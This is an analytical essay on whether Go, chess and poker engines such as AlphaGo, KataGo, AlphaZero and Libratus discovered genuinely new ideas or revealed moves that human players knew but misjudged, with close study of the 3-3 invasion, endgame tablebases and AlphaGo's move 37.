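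| | Before superhuman engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if gains of 0.6 points per move simply added up, they would come to about 18 points of win rate against an opponent who hadn't improved. New moves improved by 1.11 points, nearly twice as much as the others. Before the engines, a professional's new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than ordinary moves. Afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse.

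Shin and colleagues count only one novel move per game, the first that departs from all earlier games, and 99 percent of openings differ from all earlier games by move 21. Most of the moves in the "all other moves" group were therefore also played in sequences that nobody had recorded before. The regression compares the first departure with every other move, which is narrower than comparing new ideas with old ones.

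The more serious difficulty is that professionals may have considered and rejected a sequence many times before it first entered the record. Beheim describes a case from 1996, when Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move for White in one opening. The move had been growing in popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it soon vanished from professional play. We know players had thought of it only because they had used it before he criticised it. If he had given his students the same verdict before anyone tried the move in a tournament, the database would look the same as if nobody had ever thought of it.

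Perhaps players simply memorised the engines' moves. Shin and colleagues give several reasons to think this isn't the whole explanation:

- About 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's choice. Among the remaining 60 percent, quality still rose after 2016.
- Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, where nearly every position is new and players can't have memorised an answer.
- It rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's preferred line.
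- Novelty rose even among new moves that differed from KataGo's choice.
- The researchers added 600,000 engine moves to the database, dated just before the engines arrived, so that copied sequences would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

If engines had supplied new sequences for players to copy, adding engine games in the last test should have removed much of the novelty, unless 600,000 moves were too small a sample of what players saw. It didn't, so players seem to have been making new moves of their own. They may have learned new concepts and applied them, or they may have always known such moves and felt free to play them once engines had discredited the rules against them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Shin and colleagues don't even claim to have shown that novelty caused the improvement, which they list as a question for future research.

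### Whether the change lasted

Beheim compared the years after AlphaGo with the previous four centuries and found the disruption modest. When he classified openings by their first two moves, one by each player, the mix shifted abruptly in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level. When he mapped games by their first 50 moves, no new cluster of openings appeared after AlphaGo. The upheaval was far greater in the early twentieth century, when Japanese professionals abandoned openings that had dominated for generations and tried radical new ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a 2026 review, cites this history as a warning against inferring lasting change from short-term novelty, and notes that opening diversity was already falling before superhuman engines arrived.

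Two opening moves are a coarse measure, because a new plan that begins at move 20 of a familiar opening wouldn't change them. But Beheim's result is evidence against the idea that engines showed human opening play to be fundamentally mistaken. He points out that programs trained without human games arrived at much the same openings as people had.

Human players had also been moving closer to the engines' choices for a long time. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, researchers replayed 300 years of human games with an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero and found that it chose the same move as the human increasingly often. Agreement then rose steeply from 2017, when such an algorithm became public. The slow rise followed by a steep one suggests that players could find many of these moves unaided, but would have needed much longer to find the rest,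 or to stop thinking them bad.

The best candidate for a change in concepts comes from Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They measured how much of the board players leave unsettled at once. In each position, they had KataGo predict who would own each point at the end, added a stone at random and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. From these links they calculated a number they call tension, which is high when one move can affect the fate of many groups. They found that professionals since 2016 sustain more tension than those of 2000–2015, and come closer to the engines.

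General improvement can't easily explain this, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Beginners create it by accident, through cramped local fights. Deliberately leaving several areas unresolved is much closer to a plan or concept than any single shoulder hit. However, tension among professionals began rising around 2008, eight years before the Lee Sedol match, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Cerioli and colleagues link the start of this rise to early search programs such as Crazy Stone. Programs of that generation played only at strong amateur level, so it isn't obvious that professionals learned the style from them. Professionals may have begun to develop it themselves.

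*Matilda* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with engines having found many moves that no human had thought of. It measured how much an engine's search helps predict a person's move. Search improved predictions of professionals' moves by 2.22 percent in games from 2025 and 1.82 percent in games from 2014–15, a difference small enough to be chance. For amateurs the gain was about zero. Professionals apparently chose moves that search rates highly about as often before AlphaGo as after a decade of studying with engines. The gain was also larger later in the game, whereas Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves, so professionals' openings may have improved while their later play changed little.

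### Endgames that computers have solved

All this evidence from Go depends on an engine's opinion of which moves are good. In chess endgames nobody has to rely on an opinion. An endgame tablebase covers every position with a given set of pieces and gives the result of perfect play from each one. Programs build it backwards from checkmate. To find White's wins, for example, a program proceeds as follows:

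1. List every legal position with those pieces. For king and queen against king there are just under 40,000, once mirror images are merged.
2. Mark the positions in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Mark every position in which White, to move, can reach a marked position.
4. Mark every position in which Black, to move, can reach only marked positions.
5. Repeat the last two steps until there is nothing left to mark.

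Complete tablebases have existed since 2018 for all endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. They cover about 424 trillion positions.

Some of the wins take hundreds of moves. Tim Krabbé's *Rook handling* (2005) recalls that some fifteen years earlier, Lewis Stiller had discovered a position in which a rook and knight beat two knights in 243 moves. That count covers only the moves needed to reach a simpler won ending. In 2005 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a 290-move win with two rooks and a knight against two rooks. Later tablebases contain forced mates of more than 500 moves.

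Krabbé, a chess writer, played through the fastest mate in Stiller's ending, which takes 262 moves. He thought a grandmaster understood the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

This is the strongest evidence for plans that humans could not conceive. The result is certain, and each step is an ordinary move by a king, rook or knight, so whatever people were missing must be in the sequence. Seeing the whole solution didn't help them, whereas a player who had merely overlooked a good idea would recognise it on seeing it.

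A 262-move mate from a tablebase may not be a plan. Plans have intermediate goals, such as driving a king to the edge of the board, that let a person think about a long win without memorising every move. If nobody can find such goals in the mate, there may be no concept to learn, and people would be limited only by how much they can calculate. Tablebases prove that good play can exceed what people can understand, but that doesn't mean strange moves by Go engines do, especially when professionals can explain those moves afterwards.

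Tablebases have also overturned expert verdicts. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position for a knight against two bishops, and chess authorities long accepted that a defender who reached it could draw. In the 1980s Ken Thompson's tablebase showed that the bishops win, although it can take 66 moves. Before then, a player who considered trading pieces to reach this ending with the bishops, but decided against it because experts considered it a draw, would have misjudged the move. But the experts were wrong because no analyst had thought of a plan that would dislodge the knight for good.

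A player can also judge a position correctly but fail to find the winning moves. Chess players knew that a queen normally beats a rook, but when the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to prove it against Thompson's tablebase in 1977, he failed to win within fifty moves on his first attempt.

A player may claim a draw when fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. After computers found longer wins, chess officials made exceptions for certain endings, but they abolished the exceptions when still longer wins were found. A 243-move win is therefore a draw in tournament play, so players have little reason to look for one.

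### What would count as a new idea

Humans may have thought of a move they rarely play, so AlphaGo's estimate that a human would play move 37 once in 10,000 times doesn't show that no one had thought of it. A new sequence of moves isn't enough evidence either, since almost every Go game contains one by move 21.

Showing that engines found moves no human had thought of requires a case in which the move's purpose was new. For AlphaGo Zero's variation of the 3-3 invasion, the evidence is what professionals wrote about the corner before they had engines. If they described the same continuation and concluded that it gave the opponent too much influence, they knew the plan and misjudged it. If they discussed the invasion for decades without mentioning the purpose of the new continuation, they probably hadn't thought of the plan. Their silence would be only moderate evidence, because professionals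 don't publish everything they study.

Living players can provide better evidence, and experiments that teach grandmasters ideas extracted from AlphaZero come close to the test that this view needs.

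## The case that humans knew the moves and judged them wrongly

Go players knew the 3-3 invasion long before AlphaGo made it famous, and they were confident it was bad. Beginners played it, textbooks gave the continuation, and stronger players could explain what was wrong with it. If engines mostly overturned judgments like this one, then human players already knew the good moves but undervalued them.

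### The invasion under a corner stone

Suppose White has a stone on the 4-4 point, or star point, with no other stones nearby. Black invades at 3-3, diagonally between that stone and the corner. White blocks on one side, Black crawls beneath White's stones, and after about a dozen moves Black holds the corner while White has a wall facing the rest of the board.

Players used to think White did much better. Baker and Fan say players had long disparaged the textbook sequence as unsuitable for the opening because it gave away too much influence. In *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, Lin (2017) writes that people would have ridiculed an invasion under a lone star-point stone. They accepted it only when the usual approach from the side was poor in both directions, for instance because White had already extended along both edges. In *Learning from the Master*, a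 British amateur who posts as Uberdude adds that the invasion was already very common in the Chinese opening, a popular formation.

So players recognised the move, had a reason for rejecting it and knew some exceptions. These accounts came after AlphaGo's games, which makes them weaker evidence than a textbook from before them would be. But they appeared within months, when strong players could still remember what they had learned.

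AlphaGo Master invaded under a lone star-point stone at move 19 against Kim Jiseok and at move 29 against Gu Zihao. AGA E-Journal (2017), the American Go Association's newsletter, counts early invasions in just two of Master's 60 online games, but about 40 invasions in 50 games AlphaGo played against itself, including three in one game. Star-point stones are very common, so Master must usually have played another move, and a professional who disliked the invasion would have agreed with Master's choice most of the time.

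AlphaGo also left out the end of the textbook sequence, in which Black pushes along the second line at the end of White's wall and then connects, with White answering each move. These exchanges make Black's corner safe, but they also repair White's wall. According to Baker and Fan, leaving them out made Black's corner slightly less secure, but Black could still escape along the side or finish the sequence later, and White got only moderate influence.

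This complicates the case for misjudgement. Lin says that players still considered White's wall much better than Black's corner after the old sequence. If so, they judged the whole sequence correctly, and their mistake was to apply that judgement to the invasion itself. Lin calls the extra exchanges a "blind spot", because everyone who had learned the joseki would have played them automatically. Players therefore misjudged the invasion because they hadn't thought of stopping early.

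However, Go players were already familiar with stopping early. They often leave local sequences unfinished, and they have a word, tenuki, for playing elsewhere instead of answering. They also knew that strengthening an opponent can be a mistake, but they hadn't applied this knowledge to a sequence they had memorised as students. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in 2026, thinks the main lesson of the engines' openings is that a player can abandon any standard pattern at any moment if the rest of the board justifies it.

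### How professionals took it up

Professionals adopted the invasion quickly. Lin gives dated examples from the spring after Master's games:

- 27 March 2017: the new invasion appears in a game between Park Yeonghun and Yu Zhiying.
- 27 April 2017: Li Zhe invades at move 7 against Li Xuanhao.
- 16 May 2017: Ke Jie, a world champion, invades at move 6 against Li Qincheng.

By then Ke Jie had used the invasion in almost every official game since Li Zhe's. Lin chose these games because they contain it, so they show how soon leading players tried the invasion, but not how common it became among professionals in general.

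Their reasons changed during those months. At first, Black let White have the wall and then quickly placed a stone to limit its usefulness. Li Zhe, a six-dan professional, proposed a bolder interpretation. He said the invasion takes away White's base, the space along the edge where the star-point stone could have made eyes, so Black can attack the wall. In his game against Li Xuanhao, he followed the invasion with a move on the side that hinted at such an attack. Lin writes that ten moves later it was hard to tell which player was attacking.

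This resembled a natural experiment in which players were shown the move. Professionals saw it in January and experimented with it, but Ke Jie started playing it in nearly every game only after Li Zhe had explained what was wrong with the wall. If players had just overlooked the invasion, seeing it should have been enough for them to adopt it. The comparison is loose, because any fashion takes time to spread, and everyone knew the move came from a program that had just won 60 games in a row.

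### What a wall is worth

Baker and Fan describe two other sequences in which AlphaGo gave its opponent a wall. In one, it played six stones along the second line, which a proverb says leads only to defeat, and got about 4 points of territory. The strategy was to keep White's stones apart and then gradually reduce their influence from above and below. Baker and Fan say that most players would immediately reject this sequence.

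The other sequence belongs to a famously complicated joseki family called the Magic Sword. AlphaGo gave up its access to the outside in return for territory, then approached the opponent's wall as if it could be attacked. Baker and Fan say most players wouldn't consider this variation because the wall looks so powerful. An old judgement was therefore keeping players from considering the move. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, later played the line in a tournament and won.

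Overvaluing walls would explain why players rejected the invasion, the second-line crawl and the new Magic Sword line. That is simpler than supposing they failed to think of each one separately. But players who simply valued walls less would have misjudged another of Baker and Fan's examples, in which AlphaGo let White take three corners while it built influence across the whole board. AlphaGo was better at telling when a wall is worth something, which is much harder to learn than valuing every wall less.

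Professionals' own descriptions support the misjudgement view. Zhou Ruiyang said AlphaGo's play "makes us feel more free and no move is impossible to play anymore", and people don't call a move impossible unless they have thought of it. Clark and Kirby, who took part in the same forum discussion as Uberdude, give a smaller example. AlphaGo often played an early peep, a move that threatens to cut two stones apart. Kirby says professionals had hesitated to play it so early because it gave up the chance to play differently there later. That is a reasoned objection to the move's timing, but it comes from another forum member's account of what professionals thought.

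### Rook's pawns and sacrifices in chess

The best-known chess example is the march of the rook's pawn. White pushes the pawn on the right-hand edge of the board to the sixth rank, where it takes squares away from Black's castled king. Doknjas (2022), in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, calls this perhaps the most popularised idea of the neural-network engines but says it is "not at all new". The newer engines just value it much more than older ones did.

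Older chess engines show that a player can see a move and still undervalue it by following standards that humans wrote down. Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero beat, searched too widely to miss a pawn push, but it evaluated positions with a hand-made formula. Doknjas describes a game in which older engines rated Black's position after the opening as good, while newer ones rated it much lower.

But Stockfish's formula was a crude summary of what grandmasters know. In the game Doknjas describes, the grandmaster Alexander Grischuk agreed with the newer engines. Doknjas attributes the older engines' error partly to calculation, because the danger developed too slowly for their search to find it.

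In an interview in *Game Changer*, a book-length study of AlphaZero's games (Sadler and Regan, 2019), DeepMind engineer Matthew Lai explains what the engine did differently. Chess programmers had long known that it matters how freely the pieces can move. But their formulas applied this idea almost indiscriminately, so the programmers had to give it a low weight to avoid distorting positions where it was irrelevant. AlphaZero's network can weight it heavily in one position and very little in another. On this account, the engine didn't need a new concept to play better, because it could apply a familiar one more selectively.

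AlphaZero's treatment of material seems similar. *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* reports that the network's evaluation of material grew closer to Stockfish 8's during training, then moved away from it. One would expect this pattern if AlphaZero learned the ordinary rule before its exceptions. The pattern also helps explain the program's long-term sacrifices.

In one game against Stockfish, AlphaZero had an advanced pawn on the queenside that Sadler, a grandmaster, considered one of its strongest assets. He expected AlphaZero to exchange a bishop for a knight and then invade with its other pieces. Instead, it let a white knight take the pawn and used the time to push pawns on the other side of the board. The knight had left the centre to make the capture, the white king was stuck in the corner, and AlphaZero eventually won. Sadler writes that this strategy took him completely by surprise.

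This example supports both views. Sadler apparently hadn't thought of the plan, and he had also overestimated the pawn. Yet he could explain the sacrifice in familiar terms, as giving up material to make the opponent's pieces passive. He and Regan say much of AlphaZero's play matches 200 years of accepted human wisdom, though it breaks some well-established rules. They compare studying its games to finding the lost notebooks of a great attacking player, full of unpublished ideas.

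Other chess writers found the style familiar. Keene's review *Game changer* (2019) reports the book's conclusion that AlphaZero plays like Kasparov, attacking and sacrificing while keeping its own king safe. The Week in Chess quotes Sadler as saying that it "plays like a human on fire". Human games also contain precedents for particular engine ideas. Sadler's *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* compares a position from an engine match with one in which former world champion Tigran Petrosian unexpectedly gave up a bishop for a knight to close the queenside, a manoeuvre Magnus Carlsen also used in 2019. Such precedents show that somebody had the idea, but not that most players would have considered it.

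Top players took up AlphaZero's ideas. According to Doknjas, Carlsen named AlphaZero as an inspiration for his play in 2019. Doknjas also says a new approach against the Grünfeld became sharply more popular from 2019, as neural-network engines came into wide use among top players. In that opening, Black's bishop stands in front of the king and is a good target for White's rook pawn.

Broader measurements are less informative. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, 2024) analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that human improvement mirrored the progress of engines. Players could have improved by learning new ideas, correcting their opinion of old ones or practising more. According to *New In Chess*, AlphaZero won 27 of 50 games as White from the main line of the Spanish, then Carlsen's main opening. Top players had studied this line so thoroughly that no opponent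 had come close to causing Carlsen theoretical problems there. But AlphaZero was playing Stockfish, and its wins don't show whether the moves that followed the main line were new.

### Large bets and bad company

In no-limit poker, players can bet everything they have, so they know that they can make a bet of any size up to that amount. In Dharna and colleagues' collection, Noam Brown says that people normally bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, or $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000. Its opponents could hold the second-best possible hand and still spend five minutes deciding whether to call.

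Strong players had ignored these overbets because bad players made them, and the 3-3 invasion had a similar reputation. According to Lin, only beginners invaded under a lone star-point stone before AlphaGo did. If strong players avoid a move, nearly all the examples they see come from weak players, who choose it for bad reasons, follow it up badly, and lose. Those losses seem to confirm that the move is a mistake, so a community can misjudge a familiar move for generations.

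But Libratus's overbets differed somewhat from those of bad players. Brown says overbetting works only in the right spots and with the right balance of hands. If players bet huge amounts only with very strong hands, opponents can just fold, so players also have to bluff often enough to make folding costly. Weak players' all-in bets followed no such plan. The experts said after the match that they would overbet more, but they also had to learn when to do it.

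Players may also have good reasons to reject a move that an engine recommends. Markus Zijlstra, the Diplomacy expert, suspects that he could improve his average results by copying the program's all-in alliances. He doesn't want to, because he prefers more consistent results and hates the thought of throwing away a game in which he would otherwise do well. Similarly, a move in Go or chess may be good only when followed by twenty accurate replies. A player who can't find those replies may be right to choose something simpler, even though the engine will count this as an error.

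### Whether engines win by judgement or by calculation

David Wu, the main developer of KataGo, believes that engines are better than people mainly at evaluating positions, which would make the misjudgement view more plausible. He says engines are extraordinarily good in what he calls smooth positions, where many moves are playable, with slightly different trade-offs. They are weakest in sharp fights that demand exact calculation. They still calculate better than people on average, but professionals occasionally out-calculate them. Wu says it is unheard of for a human to outplay an engine through better long-term judgement.

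Morse goes further. After watching Shin Jin-seo's 2026 match against KataGo, he thought Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games but had trouble judging the positions at the end of his calculations. Shin might foresee three outcomes that leave him ahead by 7, 8 or 9 points, but have no reliable way of telling which is which.

These are expert opinions, not measurements. Wu describes himself as a mid-level amateur dan player, although he has spent a lot of time studying engine analysis. Both men also contradict the common assumption that computers win by calculating, so they probably didn't adopt their view by default.

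Morse adds that engines usually beat people through many tiny gains, with only an occasional noticeable mistake by the human. A professional who lost 0.2 points on each of 75 moves would lose 15 points in total, slightly more than the 14 points Morse assigns to a full stone. An engine could beat every human by that margin without ever playing a surprising move.

DeepMind later published AlphaGo's evaluations of the openings in the Master games, which offer a small test of Morse's description. In the second game, AlphaGo estimated that the professional Zhang Zilang, playing Black, had a 47 percent chance of winning at the start, 38 percent by move 18 and 27 percent by move 29. Zhang had made ordinary moves, such as a standard two-space extension along the side, and even his worst errors lowered his chances by only about 3 to 5 percentage points each. The moves AlphaGo rated higher were often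 familiar types, such as shoulder hits, or plays on an open side that ignored a local threat. This fits Morse's description well, but it is only one fast game, and all the evaluations are AlphaGo's own.

Other measurements count against a simple version of the argument, in which engines won because of how well a network evaluates positions without search. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and search added more than 2,000 Elo points. However, search also lets an engine evaluate many quiet positions and combine the results, so some of that gain may come from better judgement rather than from calculating fights to the end.

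Sadler and Regan describe a position from AlphaZero's match against Stockfish in which search changed the program's preferred move. Before searching, the network gave a bishop move a probability of 30 percent and a central pawn push, which it ranked fourth, only 10 percent. The search then evaluated where the moves led. After it had examined just 64 positions, the pawn push had an expected score of 87 percent and the bishop move 60 percent.

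Even if engines win by better judgement, people may have failed to think of the moves, because players also use judgement to decide which moves to consider. Wu himself says engines often suggest slightly better moves that professionals might not consider.

### A familiar move in an unfamiliar place

The best reply to the misjudgement view is that a player may know a move well in one setting and never think of it in another. For example, professionals who invaded at 3-3 in the Chinese opening may not have considered it at move 6 on an almost empty board.

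In *Interesting top policy move*, posted in August 2020 under the name lightvector, Wu shared a position in which KataGo's top move was a wedge, a stone placed in the gap between two opposing stones. Before any search, the network gave the wedge a probability of 43 percent and the second-ranked move only 16 percent. Several readers were able to guess the wedge once they knew they were looking for something strange, one of them by asking himself what would be wacky enough to interest Wu.

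The readers soon found older examples. One had found a 1767 game with the idea of placing a stone in such a gap, and another remembered a professional's wedge from 1984. Uberdude objected that the 1767 move had a different purpose. He suggested that for the new kind of wedge to work, the player needs stones on both sides and must not mind which of them ends up weaker.

He searched a database for the basic shape, found 18 examples in professional games, and predicted whether KataGo would rate the wedge as good before checking. He was right about the first four he described. In two of them the wedge was bad, and in one of these, from 1951, it would have lost 13 percentage points. In the other two, KataGo rated the wedge above the move played, so an amateur using a one-sentence rule had found better moves than top professionals. One of these was a game by Fujisawa Shuko, whose actual move lost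 about 3 points.

Uberdude had an advantage over Fujisawa because he was already looking for a wedge. Four positions is also a small sample, and nobody knows whether Fujisawa considered the move and rejected it. But it would be misleading to say that professionals knew this move just because they knew wedges. If they had never learned when it works, they would rarely have thought of it, and would have had little reason to play it even if they had. Pointing to the spot or reminding them that wedges can be good wouldn't have given them enough reason.

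Strong chess players can overlook simple moves. In one test position from *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a grandmaster chose one move and considered two others, but did not consider AlphaZero's choice, a bishop move to control a central square.

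## Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, on March 10, 2016. At move 36, Lee Sedol placed a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge, just above the middle of the board, to claim territory on that side. AlphaGo replied with move 37 at P10, diagonally below that stone and one line further from the edge.

### The rule it broke

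A shoulder hit strengthens the opponent on one side in return for strength on the other. After move 37, White could push down the fourth line, starting at Q10, and keep everything between those stones and the edge, while Black would get a row of stones facing the centre. A stone on the fourth line has three points behind it and a stone on the third line only two, so White would gain 50% more territory than from a shoulder hit one line lower. White would be taking territory on a line where players usually expect only influence. This is presumably why the rule Silver describes in Dharna and colleagues' collection allows shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

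The computer scientist Ken Regan watched the game live. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post from the middle of the match, he writes that he first took P10 for a beginner's move, because it let White firm up the whole right side with Q10. Lee instead felt he had to defend the upper part of the board with P11, and late in the game he had to retreat two lines towards the right-hand edge.

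### The first reactions

Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, because he thought somebody had transmitted the move wrongly. He would have expected P7, which supports Black's stones in the lower right. His suspicion was reasonable because, according to RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo Beat a Go World Champion*, AlphaGo's moves appeared on a monitor and Aja Huang, one of its programmers, placed the stones by hand.

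Fan Hui didn't understand the move at first either, but he says that after about ten seconds he saw how it fitted into the game. He had advised the AlphaGo team since losing to the program in October, so he was probably more used to its style than any other professional.

Lee left his chair while his clock was running and used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before replying. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that after the game he called himself "speechless" and said he had never felt he was leading. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as later saying he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculates probabilities, until this move convinced him that it was creative.

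Other professionals may have been less impressed. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a player called Shenoute reported reading that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves. This is weak evidence, because Shenoute wasn't sure the move was the shoulder hit.

### What "1 in 10,000" measures

After the match, Google wrote that "based on our data" the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Google DeepMind's page on AlphaGo now gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used". The shorter wording is misleading because the figure is the chance that a human would play the move, not that AlphaGo would.

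Neither statement names the network that produced the number. The published AlphaGo had three policies, and only the main one, which was trained to imitate human players and also guided the search, fits the description well. The self-play policy didn't predict human moves at all. The fast policy that played games out to the end learned from human games, but its top choice matched the human's move only 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the main policy.

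Silver and colleagues trained the main policy on games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on an internet server, and more than a third of the games were handicap games. If that policy is the source, the humans in question were not mainly players like Lee Sedol. The policy used against Lee was an improved version, and its training data may have been different.

It is also hard to know how accurate such a small probability is. The policy's match rate shows that it is good at picking the most likely move, but gives little evidence of whether it can distinguish a move that people play once in 10,000 times from one they play once in 1,000. No set of human games contains this position 10,000 times, so the policy extrapolated the number from other positions.

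Even if the figure of 1 in 10,000 is exactly right, people play such unlikely moves fairly often. With 36 stones on the board and none captured, Black had 325 empty points to choose from. If 50 of them each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a human would choose one of those 50 about once in 200 turns, or roughly once a game. Most of these moves would be blunders or slips, so move 37 was unusual in being good.

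Google gives the same 1 in 10,000 for Lee's move 78 in game four, which Lee must have considered, since he played it. The figure estimates only how often people choose a move, so a player might never think of P10, or think of it every time and reject it because of Q10.

### How the search reached an unlikely move

AlphaGo's search got its candidate moves from a model of human play, so one might wonder how it ever came to examine a move that humans hardly play. Each simulation, or walk down the tree of moves, follows the move m with the highest value of

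Q(m) + c · P(m) · √N / (1 + n(m)).

Q(m) is the average result of earlier simulations through m, and P(m) is the policy's probability for m. N is the number of simulations so far from this position, n(m) is how many of them went through m, and c is a constant that Silver and colleagues set at 5. Results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, so a difference of 0.05 in Q equals 2.5 percentage points of winning chances.

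Suppose an untried move has a Q that starts 0.05 below the current favourite's. Since n(m) is zero, its bonus is 5 · P · √N, and the search first tries it when this bonus exceeds 0.05.

- If P is 0.0001, the bonus is 0.0005 · √N. It reaches 0.05 when √N is 100, after 10,000 simulations.
- If P is 0.25, the bonus is already 1.25 after one simulation, so the search tries the move almost at once.

The table gives the number of simulations before the first look for other cases.

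| Policy's probability | 0.01 behind | 0.05 behind | 0.10 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 400 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.01 | At once | At once | 4 |
| 0.25 | At once | At once | At once |

AlphaGo could run ten thousand simulations quickly. Its play-outs ran at about 1,000 a second on each processor thread, so 48 processors could finish 10,000 in about a fifth of a second, although work on the tree and the networks would slow this down. AlphaGo also kept searching while its opponent was thinking, and reused the relevant part of the tree afterwards. A person who compares five or ten candidates does not get close to a move that far down the list.

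The calculation is only a rough guide, for several reasons:

- It ignores the favourite's own bonus. If the favourite has a probability of 0.5 and has received nearly all the simulations, the first look comes after about 18,700 simulations instead of 10,000.
- Silver and colleagues set the visit counts of new moves to zero but don't specify their starting Q. If it is also zero, which stands for an even game, an untried move starts behind when the player is winning and ahead when the player is losing. A losing AlphaGo would then try every legal move early on.
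- The search didn't use the policy's probabilities unchanged. It applied a "softmax temperature" of 0.67, a setting that makes a set of probabilities more even or more concentrated. Silver and colleagues write it as a superscript, which suggests raising each probability to the power of 0.67 and rescaling. This would turn 0.0001 into perhaps 0.001 and bring the first look forward to about 100 simulations. Under the usual definition of temperature, however, a setting below 1 makes unlikely moves even less likely. The probability would fall to around one in a million, and the first look might take tens of millions of simulations.
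- All these settings belong to the version that beat Fan Hui. DeepMind improved the search as well as the networks before the match in Seoul.

The temperature is by far the largest source of uncertainty, because the waiting time depends on the square of the probability. So we can use the example to explain how the search can reach an unlikely move, but not to work out when it reached move 37.

Even after its first visit, the move would be far from being chosen. If it stayed 0.05 behind the leading move, its second visit would come after 40,000 simulations and its 41st after nearly 17 million. AlphaGo normally added the position after a move to its tree only once the move had more than about 40 visits. Whether a move got that far depended partly on luck, because half of each evaluation came from a single play-out that ended in a win or a loss. If the network rated the new position as even,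 one lost play-out would put the move about 0.55 behind and delay its second visit until nearly 5 million simulations, while one win would put it well ahead and the search would return to it immediately.

Once a move has the higher average, the search keeps choosing it even without the bonus. AlphaGo also extended the search if the most visited move didn't have the highest average, so that a move whose better average was discovered late had time to catch up in visits.

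In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), Kat Bailey finds nothing in the same paper to guarantee that the search looks at every legal move. She concludes that another run might not have produced move 37, which seems right, given the random play-outs. Under the formula, a low probability delays a move, but after enough simulations even a slightly higher average is sufficient, so move 37 did not need the very high Q that she argues it must have had.

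### What later engines make of it

Later evaluations suggest that the advantage was indeed small. Wu says KataGo's evaluation of the game hardly changes over move 37 and the next two or three moves. Black had other moves about as good. Lee's reply was fine, and he too had alternatives.

A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25 percent before any search, which is 2,500 times Google's figure. KataGo's policy isn't a model of human play, so the difference doesn't mean that people have changed their minds about the move. The 25 percent figure does show that an engine can rate the move as a strong candidate without searching.

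AI Sensei's published KataGo analysis from 2019 differs slightly. KataGo would have made another exchange first and then played the same shoulder hit. By that analysis, the shoulder hit was right, but AlphaGo could have prepared it better.

These verdicts conflict with the story that the move won the game. Google DeepMind calls it pivotal, and Silver says the pattern it made in the middle of the board ended up winning. Regan, however, cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards, and he thinks the move hurt Lee psychologically rather than on the board. Lee played the last quarter of the game with one minute for each move and seemed to stumble for lack of time, when the 15 minutes he had spent on his reply would have been useful.

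According to Wu, move 37 was hard to find because players had to judge whether the resulting shapes would be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves. There are no critical tactics to solve around P10, and the plausible continuations and the shapes they lead to are obvious to a Go player. Wu doubts that anyone, including an engine, could work out the long-term value of those shapes by calculation alone. He says professionals at the time didn't have the intuition that this kind of exchange could be good in this kind of position. He also thinks top professionals use the same sort of intuition to find moves that weaker players would never consider, so he doesn't regard move 37 as different in kind.

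If that is correct, players who looked at P10 would have misjudged it, because they could foresee roughly what would happen and would still have disliked it. The first reactions are a way to check Wu's opinion.

### Applying the showing test

Redmond saw the move without any explanation and first thought it must be a mistake, which suggests misjudgement. AlphaGo had beaten Lee the day before, so he had reason to give the move the benefit of the doubt. Regan wasn't a professional, but his first impression suggests misjudgement more directly, because he had a specific refutation in mind.

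Fan Hui's reaction, by contrast, suggests that players hadn't thought of the move, rather than that they had misjudged it. He hadn't expected it, but he approved of it within ten seconds of seeing it. However, he had spent months around the program and knew that its odd moves often worked, so he may have approved because he trusted AlphaGo rather than because he had judged the position himself.

The broadcast was far from an ideal test, because commentators had to react within seconds and had no decoy moves for comparison. Later commentary can't make up for this. The American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (2016) describes the analysis that Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang published that September. They had six months of hindsight and AlphaGo's own assessments of the games, so we can't tell from their views what professionals would have thought unaided.

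The engines' evaluations also make it harder to say that players misjudged the move. Strictly, a player misjudges a move only by ranking it below a worse one. If P7, the move Redmond preferred, was about as good as P10, he made no error in preferring it. His error was to think P10 so bad that no strong program could have intended it. The first reactions are good evidence that players underestimated the move, but not that this would have led them to play a worse one in this game.

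### Whether anyone would have thought of it

No commentator is known to have suggested P10 before AlphaGo played it. Redmond expected P7, and P10 surprised Baker in London too. Lee thought for a long time before answering, which suggests that he hadn't prepared a reply. Probably nobody watching had considered the move, though some may have considered and dismissed it without saying so.

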